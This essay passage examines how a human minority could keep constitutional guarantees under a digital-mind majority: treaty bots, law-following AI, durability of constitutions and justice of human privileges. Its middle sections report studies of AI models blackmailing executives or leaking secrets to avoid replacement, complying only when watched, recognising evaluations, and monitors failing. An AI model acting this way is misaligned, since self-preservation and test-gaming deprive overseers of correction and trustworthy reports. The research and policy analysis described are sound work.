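A more modest plan is to design only the enforcers. A *treaty bot* is an AI that enforces an agreement between parties who do not trust each other. It could handle terms that need judgment, such as whether a food supply is "adequate", but Bostrom and Shulman expect that many such jobs would require at least human-level intelligence. They describe two ways for the parties to gain confidence in a bot:

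1. **Joint construction.** Both parties build the bot together and make it transparent enough for each to understand. This fails if one party can hide a weakness or secret function in the bot that the other cannot detect.
2. **Design by the weaker party.** The less sophisticated party designs the bot, and the more sophisticated party inspects and accepts it. The weaker side then has less to fear from hidden functions. This fails if the weaker side cannot design a bot good enough for the job.

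Both methods would probably fail under a digital supermajority because humans would be the weaker party. They would miss whatever digital engineers had hidden, and they could not design a bot able to police minds far more capable than themselves. They would have to build the bot earlier, while they were still competent to do so, but it would then fall behind the minds it policed, and every upgrade would raise the original problem again. The old version could inspect the new one, much as Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting a digital mind's earlier saved states veto later changes to it, but the old version could also be fooled.

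A treaty bot also needs some power over the parties. For instance, it might control part of the electricity grid and cut power to a government that had cut off humans' food. Digital citizens could reasonably ask what would happen if the bot made a mistake. Treaty bots also don't necessarily favor the weak. Bostrom and Shulman give both minority rights and tyrannical rule as examples of what copied enforcers could maintain.

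### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose designing AI agents to obey the law in general instead of one particular agreement. A *law-following AI* works for its boss but refuses illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out legal ones. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever doing so helps its boss and it expects to get away with it.

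They think the case for law-following design is strongest in government, especially in police forces, prisons and armies. AIs that obey even illegal orders would carry out orders that human officials might refuse. Human officials also fear prosecution and lawsuits. In one example, a prison warden punishes a rude prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops his medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. Under U.S. law, the prisoner could sue a human warden, but an AI warden is not a "person" he could sue. If the state were also immune, he would get nothing.

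Digital officials under a digital supermajority would presumably be legal persons, but the threat of punishment might still not deter them. Bostrom and Shulman note that such threats have little effect on minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore test agents before giving them government jobs. Courts could also void orders issued by agents that would break the law for whoever they serve, and law-following agents could refuse to deal with any agent not certified as law-following.

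Such an agent has to decide what the law is. If it relied on its own reading, it might act on eccentric conclusions. If it predicted what a court would say, it would have little guidance on questions courts never hear. The choice of method could matter a great deal to a minority. A law-following registrar in Alabama that read the Fifteenth Amendment for itself would probably have registered Jackson Giles, but one that correctly predicted the Supreme Court's decision might have turned him away.

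Relying on courts also makes them a more valuable target. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single judge's ruling might change the behavior of every law-following agent at once, and suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country. This would help against an eccentric judge, but not if copies of one digital judge filled every court.

More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a 2025 workshop in Cambridge. In the proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues report a concern that automatic compliance would mean applying some rules far more strictly than legislators ever expected. A human who paid a land tax one day late might immediately lose their house. Participants also doubted that the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them some rights, such as the right to a lawyer and to an appeal. Digital citizens would already have those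 rights, but they might resent a law that dictated how their minds worked. A narrower rule could apply only to digital citizens who chose to join the police or the army.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts the legal side of the proposal. Spanish courts, for example, already hear claims against investment funds that are not legal persons. Her doubts are technical. An agent that follows the letter of the law may look for loopholes, but one that follows its spirit must work out the law's purpose, which requires the moral judgment the proposal was meant to avoid. For instance, someone would have to decide whether a uniform energy price that starves humans defeats the purpose of a right to life.

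She also warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law only while it thinks somebody is watching. She cites Anthropic's stress tests of 16 leading models in simulated companies. Some models blackmailed executives or leaked secrets to avoid being replaced, and explicit instructions not to do so only partly stopped them. In another study she cites, most of the eight models tested refused over 90% of requests to help violate the laws of war. Those requests were blatant, so the result is weak evidence about how models would handle a subtle order. She recommends monitoring agents for as long as they are in use and testing them again whenever their abilities or tasks change.

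### Loyalty to the law or to humans

Even digital minds that obeyed the law perfectly would not protect humans from a lawful repeal of their rights, because they would enforce the repeal as conscientiously as they had enforced the rights. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the law sometimes compels immoral acts. In 1956, South Africa's highest court upheld the removal of Coloured voters from the common roll, so law-following officials would have removed them. Such officials would also have applied Ceylon's Citizenship Act. They would have been far more useful in Zimbabwe, where they could have protected the Supreme Court from militants and stopped the farm occupations.

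An agent loyal to humans would refuse to enforce the repeal, but digital citizens would have little reason to trust it as a police officer, because it would side with a human who stole energy from a digital neighbor. Humans also disagree with each other, so somebody would have to decide which humans the agent served, and that person might gain a private army.

A third possibility is an agent loyal to a short list of rights. It would treat everyone alike in ordinary disputes but would never help to cut off a human's food, even if the constitution were changed to allow or require it. The list would work like an unamendable clause that the agent itself enforced, and no court could correct the agent if it misread the list.

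The agent might instead only abstain. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a suggestion that military AI systems could stay out of ambiguous constitutional crises and leave them to human soldiers. There might be no human soldiers under a digital supermajority, but abstention could still help. If 40% of the police refused to help strip humans of their rights, the government would have to replace them, which would give rival factions time to react, though not much if the government could copy willing officers within hours.

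The most promising answer is probably to combine law-following agents with a human consent rule. If the rule also covered its own repeal, repealing it without humans' consent would be illegal, and law-following police would refuse to carry out the repeal even if they did not prefer humans to anyone else. The whole constitution could still be replaced, as Ceylon's was in 1972, so designers would have to tell the agents in advance whether to obey an assembly that claimed its authority directly from the people.

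### Whether trained values last

AI developers already try to give their models lasting values, with mixed results. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model. Their tests gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to act unethically in similar situations reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

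A much smaller set of examples, in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, worked at least as well. It contained about 3 million tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word), compared with 30 million or more in the sets that imitated the tests. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Misbehavior was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values.

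Training the model directly on cases like those in the tests did not improve its results on separate, broader audits. A digital police force trained to refuse a few notorious orders might therefore pass inspection but still obey other unlawful ones. Teaching it why those orders were wrong seems more promising.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's values and on stories of AIs behaving admirably. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and they found that the benefits of such training survived later rounds. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. Documents about badly behaved AIs made a model behave worse in situations similar to those described, but the effect tended to disappear once OpenAI trained the model to reason. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents showed AIs behaving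 well or badly.

The two companies used different models and documents, so both results could be right. Digital guardians would keep learning at work, so it matters whether trained values survive further training. Somebody would have to check the guardians' loyalty after each substantial change.

Those checks are difficult when a model knows it is being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on research into what happens inside AI models, describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to show no misaligned behavior in Anthropic's evaluations, but had simply become much better at recognizing them. A model that suspects a test may still behave well outside it, but its good results are weaker evidence of its character. And no test can convincingly imitate the most important situation, in which digital minds really do control the army.

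Institutions might make up for some defects in digital minds' motives. *Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) simulated a small country with 17 AI agents: ten citizens, four legislators, a prime minister, a mediator and a media outlet. The agents had traumatic memories and hidden agendas, and faced a budget crisis and a water shortage over ten legislative sessions. An automatic scan of their speeches, bills and news reports checked for attempts to hold on to power, such as banning the opposition from a debate.

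| Rules | Power-seeking score | Policies passed |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal charter, free debate | 1.85 | 2 |
| Charter protecting minorities and public welfare, free debate | 0.92 | 6 |
| The same charter, with an AI mediator | 0.45 | 9 |

The charter halved the score without any retraining, and the mediator roughly halved it again. But Srinivasan and Patapati ran each version only a few times, and the scan mostly measured what the agents said. They also put the charter's principles into the legislators' prompts, so the lower scores may partly come from models following instructions about how to talk. Real digital legislators could ignore a charter that nobody enforced.

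### Who checks the guardians

Humans might not be able to tell a loyal guardian from a disloyal one. According to *Returning to ARC*, an essay on AI safety research, even people who are optimistic about monitoring AI expect it to fail eventually. Humans who depend on advice they can't trust couldn't recognize malicious behavior even if someone pointed it out. The essay adds that different control methods will probably fail at around the same time.

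Other digital minds are the obvious helpers in upholding human rights. Bostrom and Shulman suggest publishing a digital inspector's source code so that everyone can verify how it works. For systems like today's, this would mainly prove that everyone had the same inspector. Hernandez Delgado points out that deep learning does not produce code in the conventional sense, and reading billions of learned numbers doesn't reveal what a system will do.

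AI systems are already taking over some of the work of correcting other AI systems. In Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, AI agents looked for ways to correct ten kinds of failure in other models. The results were encouraging, but Anthropic did not test whether the corrections survived extensive further training. If digital minds both repaired and inspected the minds designed to uphold human rights, humans would need some reason to trust the inspectors' reports.

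Rival factions of digital minds could each send inspectors to check whether the others had hidden something in a shared police force. They would be less motivated to report a flaw that threatened only humans. Humans could offer a large reward for proof that a digital guardian would betray them, though a faction that expected to profit from the betrayal might keep quiet.

Copying makes undetected flaws much more dangerous. If guardians differ from one another, a 3% rate of misbehavior could mean that 3% of them misbehave in any given crisis, in which case the other 97% could stop them. If they were identical, it could mean that nearly all of them misbehaved in 3% of crises. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an attacker could also experiment on one copy to find a psychological weakness, then exploit it in the whole "copy clan".

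Using guardians from several makers would reduce the risk of failure. If each design has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that makes it fail in a crisis, a force with one design fails 10% of the time. A force with five independent designs of equal strength, any three of which can stop a breach, fails only about 0.9% of the time.

The designs might not be independent. Adding a 5% chance of a flaw that all five share, perhaps because they learned from the same texts, raises the risk to nearly 6%. In Kohli's panel of AI judges, models from different companies made many of the same mistakes, which suggests that such shared flaws are likely. Having more makers also raises the chance that one of them is malicious. If any one of the five designs could seize power alone, the risk would be the chance that at least one had a flaw, about 41%, so no single design should control enough weapons or infrastructure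 to do so.

### The ethics of engineered consent

If this worked, digital minds would vote to protect humans because somebody had built them to. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether this is an acceptable way to obtain their consent. People already teach children to respect their parents and their country's institutions, but a child can argue back. Many people would object to parents who edited an embryo's genes to produce a particular loyalty, because this bypasses the child's mind.

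Shulman and Bostrom offer two replies:

- Human parents can leave a child's genes alone, but a digital mind may have no natural default. Its makers have to give it some set of aims, so they might as well choose aims with good consequences.
- An engineered human might have other desires that conflicted with the engineered one, and could grow up guilty or frustrated. A digital mind might be more unified, or its makers could add respect for humans with a "light touch" that didn't interfere with the rest of its life.

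Because there is no default, makers cannot avoid choosing, but they could still choose for the new mind's benefit rather than their own. In practice, the light touch would add little protection for humans. In the earlier example of two rival factions, resisting a breach brought each faction a benefit of 2 and a loss of 1, so a bribe of 1 was enough to stop a faction from resisting. If each faction also had a mild preference for protecting humans, worth 0.5, the necessary bribe would rise only to 1.5. A preference worth 10 would protect humans much better, but it would no longer be a light touch.

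Bostrom and Shulman don't treat consent as sufficient. They warn that an unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass whose members had all agreed to the work. They also say we should avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of being created. An engineered majority would therefore have to live well, not just agree to being created.

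They also suggest that society may owe compensation to AI systems that it has successfully aligned. Critics find this puzzling because a mind that wanted only what its makers wanted would have no aims of its own to spend the money on. Compensation helps us get along with others whose aims differ from ours, and constitutions largely serve the same purpose. If engineers could make every digital mind want exactly what humans want, humans would hardly need constitutional protection.

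A related criticism is that ideas such as consent and exploitation come from creatures that evolved a need to survive and a dislike of being ruled, whereas the makers of digital minds choose what those minds need. Guardians might have no hidden desire for freedom, and might keep wanting exactly what their makers intended after it stopped making sense. If the last biological humans died or became uploads, a billion minds that wanted above all to protect biological humans would have nobody left to protect. They might suffer, or start breeding humans. Their makers could include a way to release them from this task, but anyone who wanted to harm humans would then try to use it.

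## How long a guarantee can last and whether it should be permanent

A guarantee to biological humans would last too long if its guardians kept enforcing it after the last of them had died. Most constitutional promises end too soon. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton report in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half of national constitutions last more than nineteen years. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, also give nineteen years as the average, and count only 14 constitutions that lasted a hundred years, out of more than 900 written since 1789.

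*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) estimated that about 7% of constitutions last less than two years and only 19% reach fifty. The average lifespan was 32 years in Western Europe and about 12 in Latin America. The risk of replacement peaked at around ten years and again at thirty-five, and constitutions seemed to become secure only as they approached fifty.

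### What helps a constitution survive

Ginsburg and Melton link a constitution's survival to three features. *Inclusion* means many groups help write and approve the constitution, so they know what it says and may defend it. *Flexibility* means people can adapt it by amendment or reinterpretation instead of replacing it. *Specificity* means the text is detailed, which makes breaches clearer and can give powerful groups a stake in it.

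A constitution that humans wrote before digital minds existed would do badly on inclusion, because most of its eventual citizens would have had no part in writing it. To make it more inclusive, humans could have early digital minds help draft it, or ask digital minds to ratify it later, while humans still had something to offer in return.

Flexibility had one of the largest effects. In the 2007 analysis, constitutions that were easy to amend had a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13% for rigid ones. The estimate may be less reliable than it looks because it relied on formal amendment procedures, which Ginsburg and Melton later found to be poor predictors of how often countries amend. The U.S. Constitution is a famous exception. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009), in *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, compare it to Jeanne Calment, who smoked until she was 117 and lived to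 122, because it has lasted despite being hard to amend.

However, humans need the guarantee itself to last, not just the constitution that contains it. South Africa's constitution outlived its guarantee to Coloured voters by five years. A flexible constitution might last for centuries because the digital majority could remove humans' rights without replacing the constitution.

A guarantee can also outlast its constitution if the drafters of the next one copy it. Across 92 features of the text, the 2007 analysis found a correlation of 0.53 between new constitutions and the ones they replaced, compared with 0.98 between constitutions before and after a year of amendments. Drafters evidently keep much of the old constitution, but those who replaced Ceylon's dropped section 29(2).

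### Thousands of constitutions in one human life

If digital minds think a thousand times faster than humans and their politics keeps pace, a constitution with a nineteen-year lifespan will last about a week. An 80-year human life will span 80,000 subjective years, or about 4,200 constitutional lifetimes. If a guarantee survives each replacement with probability *p*, and political change runs *s* times faster than today, the chance that it lasts a whole human life is

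P = *p*ⁿ, where *n* = 80 × *s* / 19

| Speed of political change | Constitutions per human life | Chance of lasting if *p* = 0.99 | Chance of lasting if *p* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 4 | 96% | 99.6% |
| 10 times faster | 42 | 65% | 96% |
| 100 times faster | 421 | 1.5% | 66% |
| 1,000 times faster | 4,211 | Practically zero | 1.5% |

A promise with a 99.9% chance of surviving each replacement would be extraordinarily robust by historical standards, but at the highest speed it would almost certainly fail within one lifetime. To have a 90% chance of lasting that long, it could have only about a 1 in 40,000 chance of failing at each replacement.

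The assumption that upheaval keeps pace with thought is doubtful. The 2007 analysis links the end of constitutions to events such as defeat in war, coups and changes of leader. Some of these depend on things that faster thinking wouldn't speed up much, such as moving an army across a continent or building a chip factory. If such delays held political change to ten times today's pace, the same guarantee would have a 96% chance of lasting. A constitution could also set election dates by the calendar, if the fastest citizens were willing to wait for them.

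*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that wars and shifts of power come largely from social processes and new technology, both of which faster minds would accelerate. It also quotes *The Age of Em*, in which Robin Hanson, despite his confidence in shared law, says it is hard to offer much assurance that a society of uploads would stay stable for tens of thousands of subjective years. A cyberattack or a coup among digital officials could happen at digital speed.

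The calculation also treats every replacement as equally dangerous. If constitutions become more secure because citizens grow attached to them, a digital constitution running at a thousandfold speedup might reach fifty subjective years, and be past its riskiest period, in less than three weeks. But even older constitutions can be replaced. Sweden replaced its constitution after 165 years, which is two months at the same speedup.

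Nobody knows which of these effects would dominate. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that if upheavals kept their historical frequency in digital time, human security would require "ultra-stable peace and socioeconomic protections". The table supports this conclusion even at a hundredfold speedup, where people could safely plan their old age around a guarantee only if it were much more durable than any known constitution.

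### How AI could preserve a constitution for millions of years

*AGI and Lock-in* makes the opposite case, that advanced AI could make institutions far more stable than any in history. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. The argument has four steps:

1. **Store the goal.** Words change their meaning, but an institution could store whole minds, either uploads or AI systems, and ask them what the words meant. Digital error correction would keep the stored copies exact, and copies in many places would survive any local disaster.
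2. **Build loyal staff.** AI systems that shared the institution's goal could do all the work it needed to survive.
3. **Stop the staff from drifting.** The institution could test its AI systems, reset them often to an earlier state, and have less experienced copies supervise those that had learned more.
4. **Prevent disruption.** An institution with overwhelming economic and military power could survive asteroid impacts and volcanic winters, and stop anyone from building a rival.

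To illustrate error correction, suppose a computer keeps three copies of each bit and regularly restores all three to the majority value. If each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of flipping between checks, the majority for a given bit will be wrong at about three checks in a million. With nine copies, it will be wrong at about one in eight trillion. These rates assume that the copies fail independently, so they shouldn't all be kept in one building, where a single event such as a meteorite strike could destroy them.

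Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments for storage and for preventing disruption are solid, but they are less sure about loyalty and drift. They think people could probably make AI loyal enough, given time, because the guardians would need only human-level ability and a dominant institution could ban less loyal competitors. They are especially confident that a civilization on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, since it could stop changing. They give at least a 20% chance that a society could last for trillions of years. These claims are about what is feasible, not what people are likely to do.

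Overwhelming power is the difficult condition for humans, because only digital minds could meet it under a digital supermajority. Humans would have to help set up the institution before they lost power, or persuade the majority to set it up for them.

*AGI and Lock-in* points out that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will eventually enter one. A guarantee would then have to survive only until that happened, not through all 4,200 constitutions. If each new constitution had a 1% chance of making the guarantee practically permanent and a 0.1% chance of abolishing it, permanence would come first about 91% of the time. If the two chances were swapped, it would come first only about 9% of the time. Humans might therefore gain more from making permanence come early than from making each constitution slightly safer.

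### Applying old words to new situations

Even a perfectly preserved guarantee must cover situations its drafters never imagined. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests storing the original judge's mind. When a hard case arises, the institution would start a fresh copy, tell it what it needs to know, and ask for a ruling. The copy would have had no time to drift, but its ruling may depend on how somebody describes the new world to it.

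Suppose a stored judge has to decide whether a uniform energy price violates a right to life. If one copy hears first that everyone pays the same price, and another hears first that humans are starving, they may disagree. Finnveden and colleagues would start many copies, give them the evidence in different orders, and let them discuss the case and help choose what further copies should hear. They would treat three things as signs of drift:

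- the informed judge wants something that plainly contradicts the original rule
- an uninformed copy, given a short and faithful summary, is sure that the informed judge has broken a rule it never wanted broken
- the ruling depends on something that should be irrelevant, such as the order of the arguments.

If the copies still can't agree, the institution can choose an option that is imperfect but not catastrophic. In the energy case, it might keep everyone supplied while it looks for a better answer. A very cautious institution could also keep its AI systems away from troublesome arguments, or even halt philosophy and technology.

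This is a much better procedure than letting each generation of judges reinterpret the last one's rulings. But the copies would share any misreading by the original judge, as they would on a court of identical judges, and the misreading would last as long as the stored mind did. Whoever prepared the first summaries would also have great power, so humans would want to submit their own.

Digital citizens might also object to how the judge is treated. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that repeatedly resetting and testing human minds would raise severe ethical problems, and that AI systems might also have moral status.

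### Binding oneself and binding others

Even if people could make a constitution last for a million years, they might not have the right to. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), Jefferson argued that people had no right to bind their successors for even twenty years. He thought it self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that they may use it but cannot control it after they die. From a French table of deaths, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to nineteen years. He concluded that every constitution and law should lapse after that, and that enforcing one for longer was "an act of force and not of right". Coincidentally, constitutions do last about nineteen years.

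Jefferson argued that laws should expire even when they can be repealed, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can keep a law in force after most people have stopped wanting it. A digital majority facing a human veto could make the same complaint with more justification, since the veto would exist to prevent repeal.

Jefferson's calculation doesn't work for minds that don't die. If digital minds approved a constitution and then lived indefinitely, the majority that approved it would never be dead, so by his reasoning it would never expire. Yet if the digital population doubled every month, half of the digital citizens would be newcomers after one month, and they could object to being ruled by older minds as Jefferson objected to being ruled by the dead.

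In his February 1790 reply, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison argued that the living inherit improvements as well as land, and owe something to the dead who made them. Digital minds would inherit power stations, chip factories and the human writing they learned from, so it might be fair to hold them to a promise to support humans. Madison thought such obligations should not exceed the benefit received, which is a reasonable limit but hard to calculate.

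Madison also objected on practical grounds that frequent revision would deprive a government of the respect that comes with age, and that property would lose value as the expiry date approached. Similarly, a human with a pension guaranteed for nineteen years would find it hard to borrow against it in the eighteenth. Madison argued instead that people tacitly accept a constitution unless they object. This argument is weaker for digital citizens under a human veto, who might stay silent only because they think objecting is pointless.

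Another defense of entrenchment treats it as *precommitment*, in which people limit their own future choices because they expect to be tempted. The standard example is Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The political theorist Jon Elster applied the idea to democratic institutions in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), but later had doubts. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000), he credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with telling him that in politics people never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others". Elster thinks this is too stark but close to the truth.

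His essay *Ulises revisitado* explains why. In 1791, France's constituent assembly barred the king from bringing troops within about 59 kilometers of the legislature without its consent. The assembly was binding the king, who had threatened it with troops two years earlier. Elster also imagines a 51% majority of drafters who favor property rights but expect to become a minority, so they require a two-thirds vote for any change. Humans who entrenched their rights just before losing their majority would be doing the same, and could hardly tell digital minds that society had bound itself.

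Elster also doubts that a society can bind itself as Ulysses did, because it has almost nobody outside it to do what his crew did and keep it bound. A digital majority that feared what its successors would become might be able to solve this by handing enforcement to treaty bots that none of its members controlled. This would be closer to real precommitment, at least for the digital minds who agreed to it.

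Constitutional limits that are too strict can also backfire. Elster quotes Alexis de Tocqueville, who helped draft France's constitution of 1848 and compared the French to madmen who might fly into a rage if restrained. Digital minds that couldn't lawfully change a rule they hated might replace the whole constitution.

### The risk of making a mistake permanent

Norway's constitution of 1814 barred Jews from entering the country. Parliament removed the ban in 1851, and a similar ban on Jesuits in 1956. If the drafters had been able to make their views permanent, both bans would still be in force.

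The drafters of a guarantee for humans might mistakenly exclude uploads who deserved protection, or forbid humans to change in ways that their grandchildren wanted. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many specific permanent choices early, particularly choices that could remove the will to reverse them. Finnveden and colleagues agree that locking in bad values could be a catastrophe, but think it might be good to make some basic human rights permanent. They also suggest an institution that resists all change except through a few approved processes, such as democratic voting. An exception for voting would defeat the purpose of protecting humans, because they would most fear changes that a digital majority voted for.

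### Fixed terms, reviews and a permanent core

| Arrangement | What happens if nobody agrees on a change | Main danger for humans |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | The guarantee ends | They must renegotiate when they are weaker |
| Scheduled review with human consent | The guarantee continues | They may agree to something ruinous |
| Permanent core with adjustable detail | The core continues, and so do the details | Judges may read the core narrowly |

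A fixed term respects Jefferson's principle that one generation should not bind the next, but it suits a group that is gaining bargaining power, and humans would probably be losing theirs. In Zimbabwe, landowners' constitutional protections were safe from amendment only until their fixed term expired. Fixed terms would make more sense for rules that restrict digital minds, such as a waiting period for new voters, because the digital majority would know when the restrictions would end.

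Regular constitutional review has a short history and has had little success. Elster notes that Pennsylvania's 1776 constitution had voters elect a council every seven years to examine it. Poland's 1791 constitution provided for a special assembly every twenty-five years but lasted only two years. Its 1921 constitution had a similar provision, which also ended before it was first used.

If changes required human consent, reviews would let digital citizens argue for change regularly without letting them impose it. But each review would also be an opportunity to persuade or bribe humans. If humans had a 5% chance of making a disastrous concession at each review, the chance of at least one such concession would be 14% over three reviews in a lifetime and 98% over 80 years of yearly reviews. Reviews should therefore be rare relative to a human lifetime, even if the wait feels long to digital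 citizens.

Norway offers a model for the third arrangement. Its constitution forbids amendments that contradict its principles or spirit, but otherwise allows changes by a two-thirds vote after an election. Norwegians have made 316 amendments, in 67 different years. A constitution for a mixed society could permanently forbid killing any human or leaving any human without the means to live, while leaving the amount of energy, the design of the courts and the rules of the register open to revision.

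A short core is vague, and digital judges might follow a number more reliably than a principle. One remedy is to let the details change only in humans' favor. According to Elster, the constitutions that Romania and Hungary adopted after communism allowed amendments to extend rights but never to restrict them. Under a similar rule for humans, any legislature could raise the energy allowance above 120 units a month, but lowering it would need human consent. Such a rule lasts only as long as the constitution that contains it, and Hungary's governing party used its two-thirds majority to replace the constitution in 2011.

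Even the core of the guarantee should probably be removable, but only by humans. If they could never give it up, they could not correct a mistake in it. But if a single vote were enough, one generation could give up the rights of all later ones out of fear or for money. The constitution could require humans to approve the change in two votes a generation apart, so that many of the people voting the second time would not have been alive for the first vote.

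## Whether entrenched human privileges would be just

A guarantee that only humans can remove would bind billions of digital citizens who never agreed to it. They could reasonably ask why they should accept it, and the answer probably depends on what the guarantee does. One constitution might promise every human enough food, funded by general taxation. Another might let a human chamber veto changes to digital minds' own family and labor law, including rules on who may copy whom, what a mind owes its copies, and whether an employer may reset a tired worker to last week's state.

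### The argument from equal status

The case against both privileges runs as follows:

1. Beings that function alike and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist.
2. Some digital minds function and experience the world as humans do.
3. Equal moral status requires equal political rights.
4. Entrenched human privileges deny digital minds equal political rights.
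5. These privileges are therefore unjust.

The claim about moral status combines two principles that Shulman and Bostrom take from earlier work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Substrate non-discrimination* rules out giving a being lower status merely because it runs on silicon instead of neurons. *Ontogeny non-discrimination* rules out doing so merely because it was built rather than born. Both principles apply only when two beings have the same functionality and the same conscious experience. An accurate upload of a person would probably qualify, but a mind designed to run a power grid might not, in which case the principles leave its status open.

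In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a response to Shulman and Bostrom's paper, David Mathers (2022) argues that the substrate principle is misnamed because it compares only conscious minds. Someone who believes only biological neurons can produce consciousness could accept the principle and still deny that any digital mind has interests. This criticism is fair, and it moves the dispute to whether digital minds experience the world as humans do.

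Denying that digital minds feel anything may not justify human privileges, because on the Rawlsian view described earlier a being can be a person without feeling anything. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also argue against adding consciousness as a condition of personhood. If personhood required a minimum amount of consciousness, any cutoff would be arbitrary. If rights rose with the amount, the result would be a caste system in which some humans who feel little pleasure or pain would rank below others. Citizens would also have to prove that they are conscious, which no human can do, and a digital court could demand the same proof from humans. These arguments will not persuade the many people who think the capacity to suffer matters most.

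The step from equal status to equal political rights is the weakest. Bostrom and Shulman themselves deny that equal status always requires equal treatment. A hospital may give a scarce treatment to a younger patient who will benefit more from it. Parents may favor their own children, and a promise to one person may create a duty that isn't owed to others. Lawmakers may also have practical reasons to treat similar minds differently, such as limiting the political power of illegal copies.

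None of these examples shows that a whole class of adults may have fewer political rights forever. Voting differs from medical treatment because people use their votes to challenge the other ways the law treats them unequally. Bostrom and Shulman think the most important purpose of the two principles is to keep digital minds from becoming an abused caste, although they accept that applying the principles may require some compromise with political feasibility.

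Whether a privilege is just also depends on how far it denies political rights. A food guarantee takes tax money from digital citizens and denies them the power to repeal the guarantee, but leaves them free to govern themselves in everything else. A human veto over their labor law takes away control of their own working lives, so the argument is much stronger against the veto.

### Whether digital minds should have political standing at all

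Some people would avoid the problem by giving AI systems no political standing. Alexander and Simon name Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark as prominent critics of AI rights who worry that such rights would make dangerous systems harder to switch off. That worry would apply even to systems that deserved rights. In the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), quoted by Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, Pope Leo XIV gives a different kind of reason, that AI systems lack consciousness and a moral conscience and don't bear responsibility for what they do.

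The law already treats companies as persons but does not let them vote. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that giving companies a vote would in effect give extra votes to the people who run them. This is a good reason to deny a vote to an AI system that its owner controls, but not to a digital mind that makes its own decisions.

The argument from danger is strongest before digital minds hold power. Once they make up most of the electorate, denying them standing would mean taking votes away from existing citizens, which humans would have no means of doing.

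On the opposite side, Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, count disenfranchisement among ten wrongs that developers could easily commit while making an AI system safe. Their example is Emma, an emulation that an imaginary company builds from scans of thousands of volunteers' brains. The company tests and alters her over millions of years of her own time, then sells her labor. Emma lives under laws and economic rules but cannot vote, own property or make contracts. The company also stops her from forming political views, because they might annoy customers. Bradley and Saad think this wrongs her because a rational agent has a strong interest in having a say in arrangements that affect it.

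They also reject the reply that Emma could still have a good life on balance. Borrowing an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, they note that having once supported a colleague's pay raise does not justify stealing $1,000 from her. If they are right, generous wages would not make a human veto over digital labor law acceptable.

Digital minds under a human consent rule would be much better off than Emma, since they could vote, hold office and pass most laws. But with 100 billion digital voters and ten million humans, five million humans could block a change that everyone else wanted, so each of them would outweigh 20,000 digital voters. That disparity seems tolerable when the change affects whether those humans can eat, but hard to defend when it concerns how long a digital mind may work without a break.

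Humans may weaken their own case for special protection if they first spend decades denying digital minds a vote, since they would later have to ask those minds for that protection. Caviola and Saad's participants forecast public opinion ten years after the first digital mind appears. The median forecasts were that 50% of citizens would support basic protection from harm for digital minds, but only 30% would support civil rights beyond that.

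### Loyalty to one's own kind

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended favoring humans in his essay "The Human Prejudice". *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) explains and defends his argument. Williams starts by denying that there is any cosmic point of view from which some creatures matter more than others. He thinks that human beings matter more to us, and that we need no deeper reason.

Critics of human privilege such as Peter Singer would base moral status on properties like rationality or the capacity to suffer. Bernard Williams asks why those properties count and not, say, the remarkable abilities of insects. If they count because we value them, being human should count too, because we also value that. If they count because they are simply better, the critic seems to believe that some properties matter more to the universe itself. Williams then imagines aliens, wiser and better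 than we are, who conclude that the universe would be better without us. He thinks humans could resist out of loyalty to their species, much as a people might resist absorption by a more powerful culture.

Julian Savulescu objects that racists could treat race as a basic reason in the same way. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes usually work. Racists have tended to rely on excuses, such as false claims about intelligence, whereas most people treat "it's a human being" as reason enough. Even if that is accurate, it doesn't make the attitude fair, as Williams admitted.

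Williams also pointed out that oppressed human groups eventually speak for themselves, while animals never will. Digital minds would speak for themselves in courts and parliaments, so in this respect they would resemble an excluded people much more than animals.

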